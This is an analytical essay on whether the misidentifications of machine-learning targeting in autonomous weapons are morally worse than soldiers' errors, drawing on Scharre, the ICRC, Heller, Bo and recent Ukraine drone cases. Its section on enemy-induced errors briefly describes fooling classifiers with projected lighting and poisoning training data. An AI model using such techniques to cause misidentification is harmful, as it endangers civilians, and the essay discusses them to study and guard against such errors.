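# Machine and human error in targeting: whether shared, strange and induced machine mistakes are morally different

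## How weapons identify targets and how they get it wrong

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines it in nearly these words, and the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is similar. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that, according to the ICRC, the person who launches such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. Ships and air-defence batteries have carried weapons of this kind for decades. Newer ones, which make mistakes as soldiers do, recognise targets with machine learning, in which software works out from labelled examples how to tell a tank from a lorry.

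Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine's mistake is morally different from a human's. Those who think machine mistakes are worse give three main reasons. The errors are shared, because copies of one program have the same flaws, so whatever fools one weapon will tend to fool the whole fleet. The errors are strange, because a machine may mistake something for a tank that no human would. And the errors can be induced, because an opponent who learns how the software behaves can deliberately cause a misidentification with a specially designed object or a false sign of protection. Critics answer that a person killed by mistake suffers the same wrong whatever the cause, or that human error has patterns of its own.

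### From sensor to strike

A small drone with a camera and a computer might find and attack a tank in four steps. First, its software detects objects by marking the regions of each video frame that seem to contain one. Second, a classifier, a trained model that assigns labels such as "tank" or "ambulance" to sensor data, gives each marked region a score for each of its labels. Third, the software compares the "tank" score with a confidence threshold, a number that someone set before the flight. If the score is above the threshold, the drone treats the object as a target. Otherwise, it flies on, looks again, or, if it has a radio link, leaves the decision to an operator. Fourth, it engages the target, which this kind of drone does by following the object from frame to frame and steering into it.

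Many systems detect and classify in a single pass, but the logic is the same. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the version on Ukrainian drones as a computer that compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to fly at the match. He adds that it does not "understand" the situation the way an operator does.

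Each step can fail separately. The detector may miss a vehicle under trees, and the classifier may label a tractor a tank. A weapon may also recognise its target correctly and hit something else. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times summarises, its software most likely picked out the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people who were sheltering nearby. As far as anyone can tell, the software identified its target correctly, and the failure lay in the flying and in somebody's decision to send the drone after propane tanks in a city. Arguments about machine misidentification therefore cover only part of the harm that autonomous weapons do.

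### Written rules and trained classifiers

Older autonomous weapons follow rules that engineers wrote. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, and Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, measure features such as an object's speed and heading and compare them with stored criteria. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, stresses in an April 2026 paper that engineers can trace why such a system acted as it did. Even so, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew because the aircraft's flight matched the broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radar. Investigators could then find the criterion at fault, and engineers could narrow it.

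A trained classifier has no such line to find. In supervised learning, developers collect images and label each one correctly, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels agree with theirs. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual check, in which developers split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test shows how often the model errs on data of that kind, but not why. It also gives little assurance once the data changes (distribution shift), for instance when an army adopts new uniforms.

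A target can be correctly labelled and still be unlawful to attack. A surrendering soldier still looks like a soldier, but the law protects him. The legal scholar Hughes counts the inability to understand context among the basic limits of deep-learning target recognition. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not rely on the method unless developers can overcome that limit and make the software's decisions explainable, though he allows that its use could be lawful in some very narrow circumstances. A label is a better guide to legal status for a tank in open desert than for a man with a rifle in a village.

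### Where people stand in the chain

The usual terms, which ARI takes from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, classify weapons by what a person can still do after the machine has found a possible target. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it proceeds by itself while a supervisor watches and can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can observe and correct the weapon in time.

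How much these labels matter depends on how much time the operator has. In the Tornado case the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. After that accident the US Army put Patriot launchers on standby, so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers back to "ready" as a preparation, without realising or remembering that this would set off an automatic engagement, and the battery shot down a US Navy jet. ARI concludes that on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Two accidents with one air-defence system are limited evidence for so general a claim, but the lack of time is a problem for any weapon that acts faster than its supervisor can think.

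Well before the weapon fires, people also decide which classes of object it may attack, which area it searches and for how long, and where to set the threshold. Hughes cites the lawyer William Boothby's suggestion that the legal duty to take precautions extends to those who set the search area and the targets, and to those who enter this information into the system.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

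A weapon that decides whether something is a target can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is treating a non-target as a target, such as attacking a tractor as a tank. A false negative is failing to recognise a real target, such as missing a tank. Both depend on the threshold score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Tanks mostly get high scores for "tank" and civilian vehicles mostly get low ones, but the two groups overlap, since some tanks are half hidden and some tractors look like tanks from above. Any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some objects. Lowering it makes the weapon miss fewer tanks but attack more tractors, and raising it does the opposite.

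Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier with a threshold of 0.9 recognises 60% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and that lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises those figures to 90% and 10%.

| Vehicles in the area | Threshold | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tanks, 1,000 civilian | 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 14% |
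| 100 tanks, 1,000 civilian | 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 tanks, 1,000 civilian | 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 63% |

The last row has the same classifier and threshold as the first. Only the number of tanks has changed, and most of the attacks are now mistakes. If p is the fraction of vehicles that are tanks, h the fraction of tanks the weapon recognises and f the fraction of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags, the share of attacks that are wrong is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + hp]. When real targets are rare, even a small f can make most attacks wrong. A maker's accuracy figure is therefore little help in estimating how many civilians a weapon will kill unless one also knows where it will fly.

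Reducing both missed targets and false positives takes more skill, which can come from a better classifier, a sharper sensor or a second look from another angle. Without it, reducing one error increases the other, for people as well as machines. A sentry at a checkpoint who shoots sooner lets fewer attackers through but kills more families in cars. The two errors also harm different people. A missed tank harms the deployer (the party that uses the weapon), while a false positive harms whoever was in the tractor mistaken for a tank. A deployer in a hard fight therefore has a reason to set the threshold for firing low.

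A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that a classifier is right nine times in ten. Developers can adjust scores to match the frequencies observed in their test data, but the match can fail elsewhere. ARI warns that a targeting model used outside the environment it was trained for will give confident but wrong outputs. A score threshold stops only errors with low scores.

### What an attacker must do

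No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on them, but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Meanwhile the general law of war applies, above all Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol governs every "attack", which it defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. The United States is not a party to it, but the ICRC holds that its main duties bind all states as customary law.

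Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. These are fighters, and objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. Proportionality forbids attacking a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

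These duties require more than recognising shapes. Whether a propane tank is a military target, for example, depends on who uses it and for what, which no camera image of the tank shows. For a drone to attack such tanks lawfully, a person must first have determined this for the area it will search.

The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably know beforehand, as the words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule suggest. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A strike that kills civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake may therefore be lawful, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it hits only soldiers. For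 an attacker using a classifier, the information available beforehand can include statistical evidence, such as the classifier's error rates and the conditions under which it was tested.

The law does not specify how sure an attacker must be. Hughes finds nothing in the Protocol's commentary or in case law about how much confidence is enough to satisfy the related ban on attacks that are not directed at a specific military target. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for a lawful attack, such as 0.9 or 0.99.

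### What armed forces reportedly use

The most common form of AI targeting in 2025 and 2026 is "last-mile" guidance, in which an operator picks the target and software takes over for the final stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly a drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its maker sells the guidance module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Because the operator identifies the target, the software's typical mistake is to lose the chosen object or drift onto a nearby one.

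Drones that find their own targets are rarer. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, puts them at a small share of the total but cautions that there are no reliable counts. Russia has flown the V2U, a self-targeting attack drone, in combat since February 2025, and began AI-guided test flights of the cheaper Molniya, the type that hit Zaporizhzhia, in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Kyiv had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

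Most of what outsiders know about the Russian drones comes from Ukrainian officials and from wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia case was unencrypted, so investigators could read which categories of object the drone had been trained to attack. It is still arguable whether the weapon chose its own target. Operators sent it to a particular petrol station, and the software chose to hit the propane tank there, so the answer depends on which of the two counts as the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement in Washington about the term "autonomous weapon".

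Other systems recognise targets but do not attack them. The American Maven system picks out objects in surveillance footage for human analysts. According to journalists, Israel's Lavender and Gospel generate and rank targets for human approval, though the Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and calls Lavender a database. These are not autonomous weapons, but their misidentifications can still lead to a strike if the person approving the target misses the mistake. The distinction may weaken, as a revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

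## The case that machine errors are morally worse

The best-known argument that machine errors are worse comes from Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A person who approves every strike can stop after the first bad one, but a weapon that needs no approval may repeat the error. Scharre also argues that people may be unable to understand machine errors and that an enemy can cause them. Later writers have developed both points.

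### One mistake, many copies

Scharre measures a weapon's risk by its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the size of the warhead, the number of shots, how far and how long the weapon can travel, and how soon somebody notices the failure.

He compares four weapons that attack enemy radars and supposes that all four have the same flaw, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose presence the crew firing it already suspects. It has little time to find a wrong target, and the crew can decline to fire another. Harpy searches a wide area for radars and stays in the air for more than two and a half hours. Its operators may be unable to recall it, though each Harpy can hit only one wrong target. The other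 two weapons are imaginary drones that carry several missiles. One needs a person's approval before each shot, which makes it about as safe as HARM. The other needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

A software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of its type, so Scharre also adds up the damage that all those operating at once could do. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but Scharre thinks it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Human variety therefore protects an army against mass failure. A fleet of identical machines might fail less often than weapons under human control and still, when it did fail, kill large numbers of civilians or friendly troops, or unintentionally escalate a crisis.

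Corvinák's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) similarly argues that because mass-produced weapons have virtually identical hardware and software, errors can arise at the level of the whole system, so assessing the risk of each weapon separately is a mistake. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic applies the argument to machine learning. He writes that the faulty identification behind the Tornado's loss in 2003 was in a single Patriot battery, whereas today every node running the same model would repeat it.

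Scharre compares weapons that need a person's approval to attack with weapons that do not, rather than machines with soldiers. The claim that human errors are less dangerous rests on his remark that people are idiosyncratic, which is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it.

### Errors that nobody can explain

Investigators can ask a soldier who fired on the wrong car what he thought he saw, and his answer may change how the army runs its checkpoints. According to the argument from opacity, people can't learn from a trained classifier's mistakes in this way, and they can do little to foresee them. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers were shown pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines and labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The same classifiers generally identified objects about as well as people do. He worries less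 about the mistakes themselves than about how unlike human mistakes they were, which would make the next one hard for people to predict.

Arthur Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the problem to data. War is harsh and changeable, and the enemy interferes, so developers struggle to collect representative data. A weapon may then perform worse in use than in tests, and its users can know that failures will occur without knowing which ones. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" and says this sets them apart from other complex weapons.

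Scharre makes a weaker claim. He writes that a complex system may be predictable and safe under most conditions, but that nobody can verify its behaviour under all of them. This is enough for the argument, because a commander who knows that a weapon usually works, but cannot tell when it will fail, cannot hold it back at those times.

Software that reports the reasons for its classifications might help, but *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini 2022) gives a reason for doubt. In one experiment it describes, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but the system's explanation now attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky in the background. If an enemy can corrupt explanations as well as labels, a plausible explanation of an error may be false.

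According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must make sure beforehand that every strike a weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, whatever triggers the strike. They cannot do this if the weapon is too opaque for its users to understand or predict its output. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, which would make any use of it unlawful. Its example is a weapon that can change through machine learning after activation. A classifier that stops learning before launch does not match that example, but it could still fail the broader test of whether users can understand, predict and explain what it does.

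### Errors that an enemy can cause

Scharre points out that in war the other side looks for ways to make a system fail, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear power station wants it to run safely. He uses "behavioural hacking" for tricks that exploit a machine's predictable responses without breaking into its software. People have some resistance to such tricks. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack his own side may well dismiss it as a clumsy ruse, but an autonomous weapon cannot judge whether its instructions make sense.

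Inducing an error can also be cheap. Amoroso and colleagues describe researchers who used a low-cost projector, a camera and a computer to change the lighting on a stop sign. People would hardly notice the change, but it made an AI system classify the sign as a 30 mph speed limit. An enemy might also corrupt a model's training data, which engineers call poisoning. ARI gives the example of a poisoned model that consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Neither the operator nor the weapon would detect anything wrong at the time, because the model would be working as it was trained to. Amoroso and colleagues hold that no patch exists for either kind of attack, since both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning.

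An enemy can deliberately trigger errors that the deployer could not foresee, because the deployer has to rule out every input that could fool the weapon, while the enemy needs to find only one. Once found, that input will tend to work on every copy until somebody changes the model. Shared errors also make the search worthwhile. Few armies would spend money to learn what confuses one sentry, but they might spend a great deal to learn what confuses ten thousand drones.

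The deployer can also search for flaws. Small Wars Journal's article proposes "red teams", testers who play the enemy, with the authority to block a system they can fool. Such teams would find some of the flaws before the enemy did, though they could not show that none remained.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the whole argument out as a series of steps. Assembled from their claims, it runs as follows.

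1. Weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them.
2. Soldiers differ from one another, so thousands of them will almost never make the same mistake at the same time.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions in which a trained classifier will fail, or reliably explain a failure afterwards.
4. An enemy who finds a flaw can trigger it deliberately and repeatedly.
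5. Where no person approves each strike, the errors can continue until somebody notices and intervenes, or until the weapons run out of ammunition.
6. A mistaken killing that results from a shared, opaque and exploitable flaw is morally worse than one that results from a soldier's own misjudgement.

Conclusion: the misidentifications of autonomous weapons are morally worse than those of soldiers.

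The first five premises are factual claims, which evidence could support or undermine. The sixth is a moral claim, and the others do not establish it. Scharre's report does not support it either, because he discusses only safety and expressly leaves law and morality aside. Amoroso and colleagues come closer to supporting it. They consider the suggestion that autonomous weapons may one day match or statistically surpass conscientious soldiers, but reply that such weapons could still commit "ethically and legally disastrous errors". This suggests that average performance is not all that matters to them, but they do not say whether many mistakes made together in a disaster are worse than the same number made separately.

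### How far its holders go

Scharre, ARI and Ruzic treat machine error as a serious hazard that armies can manage. Scharre, who does not ask for a ban, wants armed forces to keep a person in the loop whenever they can, to accept the risk of full autonomy only where military necessity is very high, and to agree on international "rules of the road". He doubts that fully autonomous weapons aimed at people have much military use. ARI wants the US Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences that cannot wait that long. It also wants developers to document known failure modes before the Pentagon buys a system. Ruzic asks for tougher testing and for clear authority to switch off a faulty model in the field.

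The ICRC goes further and wants a treaty prohibiting two classes of autonomous weapon: weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, with limits on their targets, on how long and how widely they operate, and on their use near civilians. The ICRC's model is landmines, where states first tried restrictions and then prohibited anti-personnel mines altogether. Amoroso and colleagues argue for a precautionary approach that requires a high level of human control. Some writers on the deception of autonomous weapons want a comprehensive ban on any weapon that operates without meaningful human control.

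Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can contain the flaws. Limits on time and area reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, so someone who fears only a runaway fleet could accept strict limits. There must be a further reason to prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, even those that fly briefly and in small numbers.

### More deaths, or a worse kind of wrong

The case conflates two claims. One is that machine errors will kill more people than human errors would. The other is that they would be worse even if they killed the same number.

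A shared flaw does not by itself increase the number of wrong strikes over time. Suppose a thousand drones fly every day and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking a wrong target. If the failures are independent, there will be about one wrong strike a day. If they all have a single cause, all thousand drones will strike wrong targets on about one day in a thousand, and none will on the other days. The long-run total is the same. Shared flaws raise it only if they have some further effect. For example, an enemy might cause more failures because finding one flaw now lets it make every drone fail, or a mass failure might set off fighting that scattered mistakes would not.

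Scharre and Amoroso and colleagues allow that machines might make fewer mistakes than people, so whether machines would kill fewer people overall depends on how often a rare catastrophe happens. A fleet of autonomous weapons might kill 100 fewer civilians a year through ordinary mistakes than soldiers would, but risk a failure that kills 10,000. If the chance of that failure is one in 50 each year, it would kill 200 people a year on average, and the soldiers would be safer. If the chance is one in 200, it would kill 50 a year on average, and the fleet would be safer. Few people could say confidently which figure is right. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger was lost, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers.

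To test the second claim, imagine two wars in which the same number of civilians die by mistake, in similar circumstances and with the same consequences for later wars. In the first, soldiers make the mistakes, each for different reasons, while in the second, copies of one classifier make them. If the second war is morally worse, the number of deaths cannot be the reason.

Much of the case loses its force in this comparison because the deaths are equal. If nobody can learn from an opaque error, it will happen again, and if an enemy can exploit a flaw, more people will die, but these are mainly reasons to expect more deaths. Anyone who thinks the second war is worse has to identify a wrong that doesn't depend on more people dying.

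One possible reason machine errors are morally worse is that they offend against the victim's dignity. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) names human agency, human dignity and moral responsibility as the core ethical concerns, and finds them most acute when a weapon targets people directly. These concerns don't depend on how many people die. But if it is degrading for a machine to select a person to kill, it is degrading whether the machine correctly identifies a soldier or mistakes a farmer for one. Dignity may therefore be a reason to object to all such killing without making the machine's mistakes worse than a soldier's.

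Responsibility is more closely tied to error, because people look for someone to answer for a wrongful death. If no person can fairly do so, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap, the victim's family loses the chance to hold someone responsible that a soldier's victim's family would have, at least in principle. This makes machine errors worse only if neither the commander nor the developers can fairly be blamed, and if someone can be held responsible for the human mistakes in the comparison.

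The wrong might also lie in the decision to deploy. Someone who launches a weapon knowing that it will fail in ways nobody can foresee is gambling with other people's lives. But a commander who sends frightened young soldiers to guard a checkpoint is gambling too, so anyone making this argument has to explain why the first gamble is worse when the expected deaths are the same. Some would say it is worse because repeating one arbitrary decision across a whole population wrongs people in a way that separate mistakes do not.

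## The case that the source of an error makes no moral difference

Someone who judges wars by their wrongful deaths would call the soldiers' war and the classifier's war equally bad if both killed the same number of civilians by mistake. If fewer died in the classifier's war, they would prefer it, however strange the mistakes. The legal scholar Marta Bo objects to the comparison itself in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), where AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems. She argues that people and machines now choose targets together, so the resulting mistakes are increasingly hard to sort into human and machine ones. Both views conflict with the claim that machine mistakes are a worse kind, and with each other.

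### Counting the dead

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller accepts critics' claim that AI systems inevitably make errors, but points out that soldiers and ordinary weapons do too. He asks whether the difference would matter "to a dead civilian". He sees no moral argument against using autonomous weapons if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers.

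Suppose a family is killed at a checkpoint, either because a sentry mistakes the father's phone for a gun or because a classifier mistakes the car's roof rack for a rocket launcher. Either way, the family did nothing to become a lawful target and loses the same thing. The classifier's mistake is stranger, which may make the next one harder to prevent. But that matters because more people might die, and a count of expected deaths already includes them. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept everything Scharre writes about shared, unexplained and induced errors, and treat it as evidence about how many people a weapon will kill.

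The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that if robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilian lives and might become a moral requirement. He compares this with the position of Human Rights Watch, which has called the use of precision-guided munitions in cities a moral imperative. Arkin thinks robots could do better because they need not feel fear or anger and could combine information from more sensors faster than a person can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already expect.

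His most interesting reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. This applies even if the robot recognises targets no better than a soldier does. A sentry who waits to be sure that a car is harmless may die if he is wrong, so he has a strong reason to fire early. If a robot waits and is wrong, its owner loses a machine. The owner could therefore set a high threshold for firing, or send the robot closer for a better look. But whether this saves civilians depends on what commanders choose, and a commander who is short of robots or losing a battle may prefer a low threshold.

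Arkin attaches many conditions to his claim. He describes his work, which the US Army partly funded, as "baby-steps" towards robots that obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. By 2013 his laboratory had built a prototype and tested it in simulation. Arkin (2015) recommends confining such weapons to narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter or countering snipers, and to wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He wants them to fight alongside soldiers. He supports a moratorium until researchers can settle whether the weapons would reduce civilian casualties, and he would not oppose a ban if they could not.

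### How to compare a weapon with a soldier

The argument needs a comparison between machines and soldiers, but few people on either side had made one. Lena Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), complain that the debate dwells on the limits of machines and mostly ignores the limits of soldiers. They propose listing the mental tasks that a combatant must perform to obey each rule of war. Researchers would then assess how well weapons and soldiers perform those tasks now and how much each could improve, and identify the situations in which one or the other is likely to do better.

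One of Trabucco and Heller's examples is a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a combatant must recognise that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, a truck and not a tank, civilian, and carrying building supplies and not ammunition. Stress, lack of sleep or the expectation of meeting an enemy could cause a soldier to make a mistake at any of these steps. An autonomous weapon would not get tired or frightened, but current software has trouble recognising objects in crowded cities, and Trabucco and Heller concede that machine judgement still seems to lag behind human judgement. They do not claim to know which would do better with the truck. They predict that autonomous weapons will eventually outperform soldiers in some situations, because the technology is improving while training does little to remove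 human biases in combat.

They conclude that if weapons did come to comply with the law better, a ban would be a decision to "prefer more death to less death" because humans were doing the killing. They also conclude that a state that owned the better weapon would have a legal duty to use it, because attackers must take all feasible precautions when choosing their means of attack. Where a weapon could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, its makers could limit it to targets that are lawful beyond question.

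Heller later explained that to pass the test, a weapon must obey the law at least as well as soldiers would in each combat situation, rather than meet a fixed standard, and the state that wants to use it must show that it does. He expects that weapons may pass soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He answers the objection that no test can reproduce a battlefield by pointing out that soldiers' training cannot either, since an army cannot make recruits genuinely fear death. He adds that weapons can practise in far more situations than soldiers can. This extra practice helps only if it resembles the war the weapons are sent to.

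One can defend autonomous weapons without treating the total number of deaths as decisive. The philosophers Simpson and Müller do so in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), working from just war theory, in which total welfare does not settle what is right. They ask whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly and are reliable enough. How reliable a weapon or a bridge must be depends on what it costs to build, how valuable it is, how much harm its failure would do and who would suffer that harm. Suppose autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths across a country from 100 to 80, but raised them from 10 to 40 in one district where the local vehicles confuse the classifier. Someone who only counted deaths would approve, but on Simpson and Müller's approach one would still have to ask whether it was fair to put so much of the risk on the people of that district.

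### What the count leaves out

Critics who think machine errors are worse can dispute the prediction that autonomous weapons will do better than humans. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic (2025) call this prediction an "article of faith" in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller had cited a scanner that identifies weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the figure to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels, which is poor evidence about a battlefield. Heller has since agreed that company claims should be treated with great caution.

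Schwarz and Renic also hold that technical effectiveness is the wrong standard for judging killing, because only a person can understand what it means to take a life. Heller replies with a dilemma. If they reject comparing machines with humans on effectiveness altogether, they must oppose autonomous weapons even if these would kill fewer civilians. If they only doubt that machines will ever do better, they should change their minds if machines do. A critic can accept the first option and say that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives. But this objection, like the appeal to dignity, applies equally to a machine that correctly identifies a soldier.

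A better answer for the critics is that Trabucco and Heller's method measures how well weapons and soldiers perform in each situation, but not whether their failures happen together or whether an enemy can cause them. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly attacks one civilian truck in 1,000, and soldiers one in 200. The weapon looks five times safer. Then the enemy learns how to make every copy attack civilian trucks, perhaps to turn the population against the deployer or use up its ammunition. The test figure no longer predicts how often the weapon will make this mistake, while the soldiers' error rate would probably change less.

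Trabucco and Heller could add a step for shared and induced errors, and someone who judges weapons by the number of deaths would have good reason to want it. But the step requires an estimate of how often a determined enemy will succeed in inducing errors, and peacetime tests cannot provide one with much confidence. This uncertainty weakens the claim that autonomous weapons will save lives, but it does not show that a death from an induced error is worse than any other.

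### Errors that people and machines make together

Bo thinks people who argue over whether humans or machines make more mistakes wrongly treat the two as separate. Armed forces mostly plan to use AI in teams with people, and people influence the machine's choices long before an attack. They collect and label the training data and decide which features should identify a target. Some systems that look for fighters assume, for instance, that someone who regularly changes his phone number and fits certain other indicators is probably a combatant. If the software then marks a civilian who fits that description, it has correctly applied a human assumption.

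Machines can also lead people into error. Bo cites a source who told the magazine +972 that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Someone who approves a civilian as a target in that time has made a mistake, but the pace and Lavender's list made some such mistake very likely. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human error that was the inevitable result of how the rest of the system worked, even if that error directly caused the harm.

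The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 supports her. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton describes several failures besides the computer mistaking the jet for a missile. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The army had deployed its batteries to run largely by themselves because it expected heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter.

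Accounts of the US Navy jet that a Patriot battery shot down in the same war differ on whether the machine or a person took the last step. In ARI's version, an order to make the launchers ready set off an automatic engagement. In a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Atherton quotes, the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it independently.

Bo worries mainly about blame. She notes that in some aviation accidents, automated systems had taken over more of the flying, but responsibility stayed with the pilot, the person nearest the failure. She fears that courts will treat weapon operators or commanders the same way, and wants accountability to cover the whole system of people and machines. She also thinks the speed and scale of systems such as Lavender leave even more room for error than autonomous weapons do.

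Those who think machine errors are worse can accept nearly all of this and still distinguish them from human errors. A person may have put a flaw into the software, but once it is there every copy has it, and an enemy can exploit it. Scharre's argument depends on where the flaw is, not on who put it there. An investigator can often locate the flaw by asking what would have happened with another crew and the same software, or with the same crew and different software. If the Tornado's flight would have matched the criteria for a missile in any Patriot battery, the classification error was shared, even though the Tornado's crew would not have died without other failures. Atherton, who stresses how many things went wrong, still concludes that AI brings new difficulties in "the nature of the error" and in explaining it.

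Bo's argument is also weaker for a weapon such as the drone that flew towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia with no radio link. People chose its targets in advance, but there was no operator during the attack whose judgement the software could influence.

### Where the two views conflict

Showing that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers do requires figures for both, and Bo doubts that anyone has them. Armed forces keep much of the relevant information secret, and she asks how the two can be compared without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies have extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot.

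Bo's point about mixed causes raises another problem for this evidence. Trabucco and Heller cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. Whoever made the estimate had to decide which deaths to attribute to a person's mistake, and that decision may be arbitrary if a sensor or a computer misled the person.

Heller can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing total deaths when soldiers act alone, when they act with AI advice, and when weapons act by themselves. Those deaths can be counted without deciding who caused each one, so Bo's argument is a stronger objection to assigning blame than to counting deaths. Heller comes close to making this comparison when he treats the effect of human-machine teaming as an empirical question. If the machine's advice is poor, people may trust it too much, and if it is good, they may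 ignore it and do worse than the machine would alone. He concludes that people should be in the loop when autonomous weapons can't be trusted and out of it when they can.

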